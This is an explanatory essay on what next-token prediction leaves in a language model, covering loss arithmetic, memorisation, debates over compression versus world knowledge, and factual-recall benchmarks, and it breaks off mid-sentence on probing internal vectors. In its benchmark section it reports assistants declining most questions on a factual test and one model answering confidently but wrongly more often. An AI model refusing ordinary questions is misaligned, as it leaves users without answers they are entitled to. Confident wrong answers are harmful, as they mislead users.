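# What next-token prediction leaves in a language model: facts about the world and memorised text

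## What next-token training is and how it can leave facts and text in a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it by next-token prediction. They run the network over a huge collection of books, web pages and computer code, and keep adjusting the numbers inside it so that it gives more probability to the text that actually follows. A model with only this training can complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou", and can continue some famous novels from their opening words in the novelist's own words, even though nobody gave it a list of facts to learn or marked any document for it to memorise. Both abilities follow from how training scores predictions.

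### Tokens and probabilities

The network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one an ID. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and punctuation marks have tokens too. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in which "induction" is number 14355, as Pietsch (2026) notes in *Words as Difference Makers*. Some current vocabularies exceed 200,000 tokens. Developers commonly build the vocabulary from a body of text by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. Common words end up as a single token, while a rare name usually takes several. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer of this kind with 196,608 tokens, built on a corpus with extra Korean.

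The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

### What a bad prediction costs

Training needs one number for how bad a prediction was. That number is the loss: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Over a whole text the losses simply add up:

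loss = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the probability the model gave it on the strength of all the tokens before it. A true token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability ½ costs one bit, and each further halving adds another bit. (In practice developers mostly use natural logarithms and average over tokens, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

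The word "bit" is literal here, because a compression program can use a language model's probabilities to store each true token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A model with a lower loss therefore produces a smaller file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that current training thus has a "maximum-compression objective", even if nobody uses the model to compress files. In the working compressor that *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) describes, the program that unpacks the file must run the identical model, because it has to regenerate the same probabilities at every step. Developers also use bits to compare their models. The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares it with two earlier models in bits per byte on text kept out of the training. Counting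 per byte makes the comparison fair between models whose tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

Now take the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and pretend for simplicity that the name of every capital is one token.

| The model's prediction | Probability of "Ouagadougou" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary | 0.002% | 15.6 bits |
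| Spread evenly over 200 capitals | 0.5% | 7.6 bits |
| 90% on Ouagadougou | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| 90% on one wrong capital, the rest spread over the other 199 | 0.05% | 11.0 bits |

An untrained network starts somewhere near the first row. A model can reach the second by learning that the name of a capital normally follows these words. General skill with English isn't enough to reach the third row, because the name can't be inferred from the six words before the gap. Something specific to Burkina Faso has to be in the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets and that stay fixed when people use the model. This reduces the loss by about 7.5 bits each time the name comes up in such a place, or around 7,500 bits if that happens a thousand times in the training text. The last row shows that a confident mistake produces a higher loss than spreading probability evenly.

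Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each batch of text, it calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The upward push on the true token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When Ouagadougou has a probability of 0.5%, each occurrence of the sentence pushes its score up at almost full strength. At 90%, the push is a tenth of full strength. Each occurrence makes the right name somewhat more probable in that context, and after enough of them the model produces it, without any step dedicated to storing the fact.

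This argument covers what lowers the loss, but not how the weights do it. A network might learn a general link between the country and its capital that works in any sentence about either, or it might learn a separate pattern for each common wording. The general link takes less capacity if the fact appears in many wordings, which gives some reason to expect it, but the 7.5 bits are the same in both cases.

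### When a passage is worth storing

The same arithmetic applies to whole passages. Suppose a model with a good general command of English needs an average of 3 bits per token to encode a 50-token passage it has never met, or 150 bits in total. If the passage occurs once in the training text, storing it in the weights would take roughly as many bits as it saves, so there is nothing to gain. If it occurs 300 times, as a famous poem or a standard software licence easily might, encoding every occurrence without storing the passage would take 45,000 bits. Storing it once, in roughly 150 bits, would remove nearly all of that total.

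Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe this trade-off in general terms. They treat training as writing a two-part description of the text. The first part is the model, and the second is the extra information needed to reproduce the text using the model. A regularity belongs in the model if it recurs often enough that including it shortens the whole description. When space is short, grammar goes in first because it helps in every sentence, then widely repeated facts, then rarer ones, and the rest is left out. This account is an idealisation, since gradient descent doesn't explicitly make these comparisons and developers fix the number of weights in advance. But space is short in practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about twenty tokens per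 weight, and a weight can hold only a few bits.

Experiments support the point about repetition. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab continued training partly trained models in two versions, one of them with a chosen passage inserted at a fixed rate. The models needed many repeats before they could reproduce the passage word for word. Passages with their tokens shuffled were harder to memorise for models further along in training. The arithmetic would lead us to expect this, because a general command of English makes much of an ordinary passage predictable, leaving less to store, but doesn't help with a scrambled one.

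### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek-V4 modifies the design in several ways but keeps its basic plan. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design by following a single token through the network. Four parts are enough to understand what comes later.

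At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a general-purpose entry for the token at that position. (Researchers call it the residual stream.) The vector then passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer has two components, and both read the running vector and add something to it:

- Attention moves information between positions. At the word "bank" it can bring in material from "water" and "mud" earlier in the sentence, so that the vector comes to stand for a riverbank. It can only reach backwards, because each prediction has to rest on the preceding text alone.
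- The feed-forward layer transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. It can combine what attention has brought in, for instance "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and add associated material such as San Francisco. Feed-forward layers hold more than two thirds of the weights, by Beckmann and Queloz's count.

After the last layer, the model compares the running vector at the final position with every token in the vocabulary to get the scores that become probabilities. Because the components add to the vector rather than overwrite it, a researcher can stop the computation partway, read off what the model would predict at that point, and see how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

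In most recent models each feed-forward layer is divided into many separate blocks, and only a few run for each token. This is why DeepSeek-V4's larger model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token.

### What a base model does with a prompt

A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. It continues whatever document it is given, including one that begins with a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more questions like it, since lists of questions are common on the web. This doesn't show that the name Paris is missing from the weights, because the text is likely to continue as a quiz sheet, where the next line is another question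 rather than the answer.

Prompting a model with half of an encyclopedia sentence works better. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush. With no instruction to stop, it went on to the governor of Florida in 2006, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under a law on internet gambling, and finally a remark that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. The model produced the right name because that name would come next in a text that began like that.

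The third kind of prompt is a half-finished dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how to make a rudimentary assistant from a base model without further training. The prompt is a transcript in which a human makes requests and an assistant gives helpful replies. It ends with a new request and the start of the assistant's next turn, so the most probable continuation is a helpful reply. An early version of the method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

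Some caution is needed in using recent base models as evidence here. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that the training text of models such as Llama may have included other language models' output. If a recent base model replies like an assistant, it may have been trained on many assistants' replies. The paper prefers davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of such output.

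Developers train a base model further to make it a dependable assistant. This assistant training (also called post-training) has several stages. The first, instruction tuning, uses the same next-token loss on example conversations in a fixed format, where special tokens mark who is speaking. As Lambert explains, developers usually count the loss only on the assistant's replies, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. In the next stage, people or other models compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. A newer stage rewards the assistant for solving problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. When OpenAI first did assistant training on a large scale, with the InstructGPT models, it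 took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The share has grown considerably since then. DeepSeek-V4's developers train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, then train one final model to match them all.

### Stored knowledge and verbatim memorisation

Stored knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone, without searching for them or reading them in the prompt. The definition depends only on what the model can do, so a fact counts as stored even if the model doesn't understand it or the fact is spread across the network.

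A model has memorised a passage verbatim if it has stored the passage from its training text and can reproduce it word for word, or nearly so. The Stanford AI Lab's example is the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book. Given the sentence up to "perfectly normal," most models with around seven billion weights continue "thank you very much". The usual tests give a model the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the original, but a match does not prove that the model stored the passage. For example, Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, correctly continued a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its training text. The Stanford researchers found that a copy of the model saved before training reached the list produced the same continuation, because the list was predictable enough to continue without having been seen.

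Knowing a fact and memorising a text can overlap. If the capital of Burkina Faso appeared in a model's training data only in one fixed sentence, the model might memorise that sentence as a string of words, complete it correctly, and fail when the question was worded differently. Telling the two apart therefore requires changing the wording and checking whether the answer is still correct.

Writers often call both properties emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them in or trained for them separately. No engineer typed in a table of capitals, and the loss has no term for factual accuracy or recitation. Beckmann and Queloz use the word this way when they describe internal representations as "not explicitly programmed, but emerge" from next-token training. Emergent properties in this sense can appear gradually. Pan and colleagues trained models of increasing size on artificial text about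 invented people, some mentioned far more often than others. The smallest models learned only about the people mentioned most often, and larger models learned about progressively rarer ones.

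## The main views of what a trained model contains

A model can lower its loss by storing both facts and passages in its weights, but that doesn't settle how to describe what it contains. Some people see a trained model as a compressed version of its training text, and others see it as a store of facts about the world. A third view, that the model holds only patterns of word use, is shared by academic critics who deny that it contains facts and AI companies that deny that it contains copies of its training text.

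### Compressed text

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), gives the best-known version of the compression view. Chiang asks the reader to imagine losing the internet and having to save all its text on a server with room for one per cent of it. Lossless compression, which restores the original exactly, wouldn't shrink the text enough, so you would need lossy compression, which keeps statistical regularities and discards the rest. You then couldn't search the server for an exact quotation, "because the words aren't what's being stored", so you would build an interface that answers questions with the gist of the text. Chiang suggests that ChatGPT is more or less a system of this kind.

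Chiang's analogy with lossy compression explains fluent mistakes well. In 2013 workers at a German construction company found that their Xerox photocopier had labelled all three rooms on a floor plan as 14.13 square metres, when the areas on the original were 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42. To save space, the machine's software stored a single copy of regions that looked alike, and it had stored one label for all three rooms, which it printed sharply each time. Chiang thinks hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, are the same kind of error. A program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of it will invent a good deal, and the inventions will be as grammatical as the rest. He thinks the loss also explains why people credit ChatGPT with understanding. A lossless version would answer by quoting web pages and would look like a search engine, but ChatGPT paraphrases, which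 reminds people of a student who has understood the material.

He also said the analogy would stop applying if a model's output were as good as its input, so that companies were willing to train new models on it. Companies now do some of this training, as DeepSeek-V4's developers did with their specialist models. That counts against the idea that copies of copies must get steadily worse, but it doesn't show what form the information takes in the weights.

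Chiang thought such a model could not quote its training text exactly, so rights holders need a stronger claim than his. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, argues that a model's parameters "encode retrievable copies of many of those training works". Its first example is a five-part series on predatory lending in New York's taxi industry, which it says GPT-4 will recite at length "with minimal prompting". The complaint attaches scores of further examples and alleges that these are a small fraction of what the weights contain.

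The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) describes a language model as "essentially a huge database of contexts" and the tokens most likely to follow them. On this view, the model generates text by repeatedly finding a likely next token for the current context, and where the database is detailed enough, it can reproduce an entire book. The database can't be literal, because the weights are far too small to hold an entry for every context. A model that stores some books nearly whole must store most of its training text in far less detail.

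### Facts about the world

Two papers gave the second view its usual form. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) proposed using a language model in place of a knowledge base, a database of facts in a fixed form such as "Dante – born in – Florence". A user would query the model with a sentence that has a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The advantage is that nobody has to list the possible relations in advance or label text by hand. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) turned to closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights alone.

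Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a reason to expect such knowledge. In a March 2023 talk, quoted in Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, he called text "a projection of the world". He argued that people, places and events leave traces in what people write, so a network that compresses the writing very well ends up representing whatever produced it. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes him saying in an interview that year that good prediction "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind the token. His example, recorded in the web note *predicting the next word leads to real understanding*, is a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is" and then stops. To give the right name a high probability, the model has to have followed the clues, because knowing which names are common in novels would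 help only a little.

A model could also predict the novel's text by having memorised it, so the example works only for a book the model hasn't seen. Even then, it shows what excellent prediction would require, not what a given model has achieved. Marks and colleagues make a similar argument with an example that is harder to answer from memory. They point out that a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and by the same reasoning a strong predictor needs factual knowledge.

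Chiang accepted that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. He denied that models had worked out those rules, because GPT-3 was nearly always right on two-digit sums but right on only 10% of five-digit ones, and seemed not to carry the 1. That evidence is now out of date. Three years later, Marks and colleagues mentioned the advanced mathematical abilities of language models in passing, while noting that the models sometimes give 9.11 as greater than 9.9.

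Arithmetic suits Sutskever's argument from understanding, though, because a short rule generates endless examples. No rule gives the capital of Burkina Faso, so for arbitrary facts like this, his argument adds little to the point that learning them lowers the model's loss.

### Word patterns without meaning

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) deny that a language model has facts about the world. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* they describe it as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they combine, "without any reference to meaning". A word has a form (its spelling or sound) and a meaning, which connects the form to things outside language and to what a speaker wants to communicate. They argue that training text contains only the forms, so a model can learn that "Ouagadougou" follows "The capital of Burkina Faso is" without having anything that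 connects the name to a city. Readers supply that connection, because people habitually look for an intention behind fluent language. On this view, a model produces true answers and hallucinations in the same way, and it is a mistake to say that it knows something in either case.

In Chiang's example of such a pattern, phrases like "supply is low" often appear on the web near phrases like "prices rise". A chatbot that has learned this correlation can correctly answer a question about shortages, and one that has learned enough correlations might sound like an economist.

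Part of the dispute with Sutskever is about what counts as knowledge, and no experiment will resolve that part. Someone who agrees with Bender and colleagues can still accept that a model has stored knowledge, since that term doesn't require understanding. Researchers can, however, test whether the model's answers depend on familiar strings of words.

### Patterns without copies

AI companies also talk about patterns when they discuss copyright. When the US Copyright Office asked for comments on AI in 2023, OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model, according to The Atlantic. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's comment gave the example of an image model that learns what a cup is by abstracting from pictures of cups, without building an internal database of them. Google told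 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, that training represents features of the data by giving them weights, and that the data itself does not "stay". Another statement published by WIPO argues that training uses so many works that no single one is essential, so nobody can reliably trace an output to a particular work.

All of this is consistent with models having facts. One submission quoted in PetaPixel's *Here's Why AI Companies Think They Can Use Photographers' Work Without Compensation* (2023) compares training to reading a book and learning "the facts and ideas within it". Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, so a company has a legal interest in a model that retains the facts but not the wording. This puts the company's position much closer to Sutskever's than to Bender's.

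OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes recite training text. In its public reply to the lawsuit, quoted by Jane Friedman, it called memorisation "a rare failure of the learning process" that is more common when the same content appears more than once in the training data. The compression arithmetic supports the point about repetition but gives no reason to call memorisation a failure.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) treats it as uncontroversial that a model encodes information about its training data, but denies that this makes the model a database of that data or a copy in the legal sense. The US Copyright Office disagrees where a model has memorised a work, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*.

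### What assistant training changes

People also disagree about where an assistant's abilities come from. *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", the next-token stage, and that assistant training teaches the model which formats to use with people (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for assistant training, and Zhou and colleagues used 1,000.

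Marks and colleagues describe a related idea, common among developers, that assistant training mainly elicits abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model that can write good code often writes bad code because bad code is often the more likely continuation, and later training makes good code the default. In their own account, assistant training refines one of the many characters the model learned to imitate, the helpful assistant. However, they say it is very poorly understood whether later training only elicits existing abilities, and they think it can probably teach new ones too.

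"Knowledge" and "capabilities" are loose terms, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to replace them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program may also use a model's weights, θ. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

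I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long. One that can call on a trained model might need only a prompt, a few training examples or a small adjustment to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. How short a program must be to count as superficial is a matter of judgement.

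Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They agree that a model picks up the right style from a handful of examples, but argue that its reasoning keeps improving with many more examples and that it can learn facts from after its pretraining ended. Nathan Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, also rejects the idea that training on human preferences is "just style", arguing that, when done well, it improves mathematics and coding too.

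In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong but describes assistant training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a chassis and engine and then gains a lot of speed by improving the aerodynamics. He objects mostly to the word "superficial", and his examples are skills rather than facts. The clearest disagreement about whether assistant training supplies new facts is between Zhou and Raghavendra.

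### Where the views part

Few of these writers put their views as predictions, so some of the answers here are inferences from their arguments.

1. Can a model answer questions about the world without looking anything up? Everyone can expect correct answers to common questions. Chiang would add plausible errors wherever compression has lost the detail, and Sutskever would expect the answers to improve as prediction does.
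2. Is a fact stored apart from the words that taught it? If the model holds facts, it should be able to use what it learned from one sentence in answering a very different one. If it holds text or word patterns, it should do worse as the question moves away from the wording it was trained on.
3. Does the network have an identifiable step that looks a fact up? The fact view suggests that it does, and that altering the step would change the answer in every wording. A collection of word patterns would need a separate change for each.
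4. How much of a passage must someone supply before the model recites the rest? Very little, if the Times is right. OpenAI's reply implies that it takes long excerpts and deliberate effort, and Chiang's essay that no amount would do.
5. Do the weights contain a copy of the text? The Times answers yes and the companies no. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, told The Atlantic that he wasn't sure whether a model contains a book or a set of instructions for making one on request.
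6. How much fits in a model, and what does training leave out? Chiang's analogy suggests that everything gets blurrier. A store of facts would more likely hold the common ones intact and lack the rare ones.
7. Does a model have any signal of which facts it lacks? Chiang and Bender give reasons to doubt it, since recall and invention come from the same process. If facts are distinct items in the weights, a missing one might leave a trace that the network can use.
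8. Does assistant training add knowledge or give access to it? Zhou and colleagues would expect the base model to hold nearly everything its assistant can tell you. Raghavendra and colleagues would expect further training to add to it.
9. Does what a model has read about assistants shape its conduct as one? Marks and colleagues expect so, because the assistant is a character drawn from that reading. If later training built the assistant's conduct from scratch, the reading would matter much less.

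## Can a model answer questions about the world without looking anything up?

Yes, the best current models can, without a search tool or documents in the prompt, answer most of the questions in a test written so that only experts would know the answers. It is harder to tell what a correct answer shows, because the model may have guessed, and the early tests made guessing easy.

### The first tests

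In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test called LAMA by turning thousands of database entries into sentences with a gap, like the one about Dante's birthplace. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and the main score was how often it ranked the right one first. The models got no further training, so anything they got right came from weights they already had. The best model they tested was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, which differs slightly from next-token prediction, but learning facts lowers its loss in the same way.

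The largest part of LAMA had about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, such as a country's official language or the maker of a product. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3% of them. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0%, so the overall result isn't very impressive. But results varied widely between relations. BERT-large scored 74.5% on those where each subject has its own answer, such as capitals, compared with 1.8% for the baseline. It was barely ahead, at 24.3% against 22.0%, on those where a subject can have several answers and share them with other subjects, such as diplomatic relations between countries.

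Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested Google's T5 models on real questions. These models had also learned by filling gaps in text, and the researchers trained them further on questions paired with answers before testing them on other questions. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz-league websites, scores rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million weights to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. With further training on filling in names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, the best version scored 61.6%.

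The automatic marking program was too strict. On another set of questions, it accepted only "florida" as the place from which the US launches space shuttles, and rejected "kennedy lc39b". Roberts and his colleagues checked 150 rejected answers by hand and found that 40 were acceptable.

GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, was a closer test of next-token prediction, because nobody trained it on the question sets. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions with no solved examples in the prompt and 71.2% with 64. On WebQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, examples raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5%. The examples don't contain the answers to the test questions, so they probably helped by making clear what sort of document the model was continuing, which a bare question doesn't do for a base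 model.

Larger models in this period answered far more questions correctly. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports TriviaQA scores for a family of models given 64 examples each. The scores rose from 1.0% for the model with 44 million weights to 57.2% for the largest, Gopher, with 280 billion.

### Current scores

Developers have largely moved on to harder questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources, and the company discards those that are too easy for leading models. Answers have to be exact. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as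 partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The main score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A model that knows nearly everything can therefore still have a high rate. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the share of correct answers and either the hallucination rate or the net score. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% incorrectly.

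| Test version and date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| v1, November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| v1, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| v1, November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| v1, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| v1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

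The September row comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which also reports that Fable 5.1 did not attempt 6.6% of the questions. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement.

A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a net score equivalent to 57 for Mythos 5.1. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, a net score of 43. Anthropic used only the published questions, and Mythos has looser safeguards. Fable's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, which may account for part of the gap.

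A model can also score low because it declines to answer. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, sport and art. The *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of them when given only the question, so it could not have scored above 36% whatever facts it had stored. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding to each question a note that starts with "This is a guessing game, not a test". Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

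Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Claude Opus 5 answered 7 percentage points more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly than Opus 4.8 did, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. Some of its extra correct answers may be lucky guesses on questions that Opus 4.8 would have declined to answer.

All of these recent scores belong to assistants, and many of the models also think before answering. The scores show what the finished weights can produce, not what next-token prediction alone put there. GPT-3 is better evidence for the latter, as are the small base models that Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained on Wikipedia alone in *LMEnt*. They rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence, so "What TV network does Funny or Die Presents air on?" became "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". A model with at most a billion weights completed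 7.4% of these correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. Next-token training alone can therefore enable even a small model to answer questions about common facts correctly.

### Guessing from names

One of LAMA's sentences was "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". BERT-large's five most probable words were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is right, but someone who had never heard of Conti could have guessed the same five Italian cities from his name.

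Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020), in *BERT Is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, argued that some of BERT's apparent knowledge was guesswork based on names, such as guessing that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. They removed questions whose answer was part of the subject's name, as Apple is in "Apple Watch", and questions about people whose names alone let BERT guess the answer. BERT's precision on the remaining questions was much lower. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid the subject of each sentence as well as the answer, and the overall distribution of BERT's predictions stayed much the same. This suggests that BERT was mostly predicting what usually follows a phrase like "was born in", whoever the sentence was about.

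Other changes to the sentences exposed the same weakness. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes versions of LAMA with "not" added or a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The extra word wouldn't mislead a person who knows that birds fly. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this work, reports that BERT's accuracy "drops precipitously" when researchers add negations or irrelevant statements.

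LAMA's own results suggest that the objection holds for some kinds of fact but not others. BERT-large got 16.1% of birthplaces right but only 1.4% of birth dates, which was below the score for always giving the most common date. That gap is consistent with guessing from names, since a name is a fair clue to a country but almost no clue to a date. But BERT's 74.5% on capitals is hard to explain as a habit of giving common answers, because a model that always named the same capital would almost never be right.

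Later tests leave less room for guessing. Dates and numbers make up 41% of the answers in SimpleQA Verified. Its questions were also selected to be difficult for GPT-4, which should have removed many that a model could guess from a name. AA-Omniscience questions require exact figures, case names and error types, and wrong answers lose marks. A model that mostly guessed at facts such as the heating value of coke would have a net score well below zero, as most models did in November 2025. Fable 5.2 got 79% correct and 12% wrong, which can't come from that kind of guessing.

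In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, rejecting any whose answer seemed trivial or easy to guess from the preceding text. They then gave each model the article up to the missing name or date, with thinking turned off. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95–98% of the facts. This is strong evidence that the models weren't just guessing from names, although a language model judged which answers were guessable. The prompts also contained a median of 100 words from the original article, so a model might do well by remembering the article's wording rather than the fact. The same models did worse on freshly worded questions.

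A model can also answer questions without knowing much if the test was in its training data. TriviaQA's questions came from public quiz sites, and GPT-3 was trained on a crawl of the web, which may have included some of the questions with their answers. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) used a different set of questions, written about Wikipedia passages, and found that a smaller model, BART, still struggled both to remember details and to use the ones it remembered. Epoch AI suspects that a more recent model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had SimpleQA Verified in its training data. Artificial Analysis can check for such leaks because it keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1 of its test, it compared 86 models on the public and private questions. Their net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public ones,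 whereas leaked answers would have made those scores higher.

These controls deal with leaked tests, common answers and guesses from names. They don't rule out the possibility that BERT had learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences, which Petroni and colleagues raised about their own results.

### Recent events and training cutoffs

Capitals seldom change, but elections, trials and football seasons produce new facts after training ends and a model's weights stop changing. Developers therefore publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text stops. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026.

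A model knows less about the last months before its training cutoff than about earlier periods. Suppose one election took place two weeks before the cutoff and another ten years earlier. The training text contains only two weeks of writing about the recent election, some of it based on early counts. It contains the original news reports about the older one, plus a decade of encyclopedia articles, histories, court cases and passing mentions. Because the older result is mentioned so much more often, it is much more likely to end up in the weights. For this reason, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the model's training data ran to July 2025 but that its knowledge was most reliable only up to January 2025.

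The gap can be much wider for particular sources. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles and calculated a model's loss on each. The model's effective cutoff for that source is the date of the version with the lowest loss, which is the version its weights fit best. For many models this was well before the stated cutoff. The researchers traced the difference to the way developers assemble training text. A new crawl of the web contains many old copies of pages, and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. A model trained on a crawl from 2023 may therefore have been trained mostly on an article's versions from earlier years.

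An out-of-date answer is easy to mistake for a hallucination. When T5 was asked who was secretary of state for Northern Ireland, it answered James Brokenshire. The expected answer was Karen Bradley, his immediate successor. Roberts and colleagues classed the question as unanswerable without a date, which seems fair, but a user who wanted the current minister would have got the wrong name.

The headline scores barely measure this problem. In the first version of AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions were about information first made public in 2025, the year of the test, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change. A model could therefore do very well on both tests and still be unreliable about the last six months before its cutoff.

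### Reading places and dates from the internal vectors

Researchers can also look for facts without asking a question. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of tens of thousands of places to Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the running vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear map, which multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

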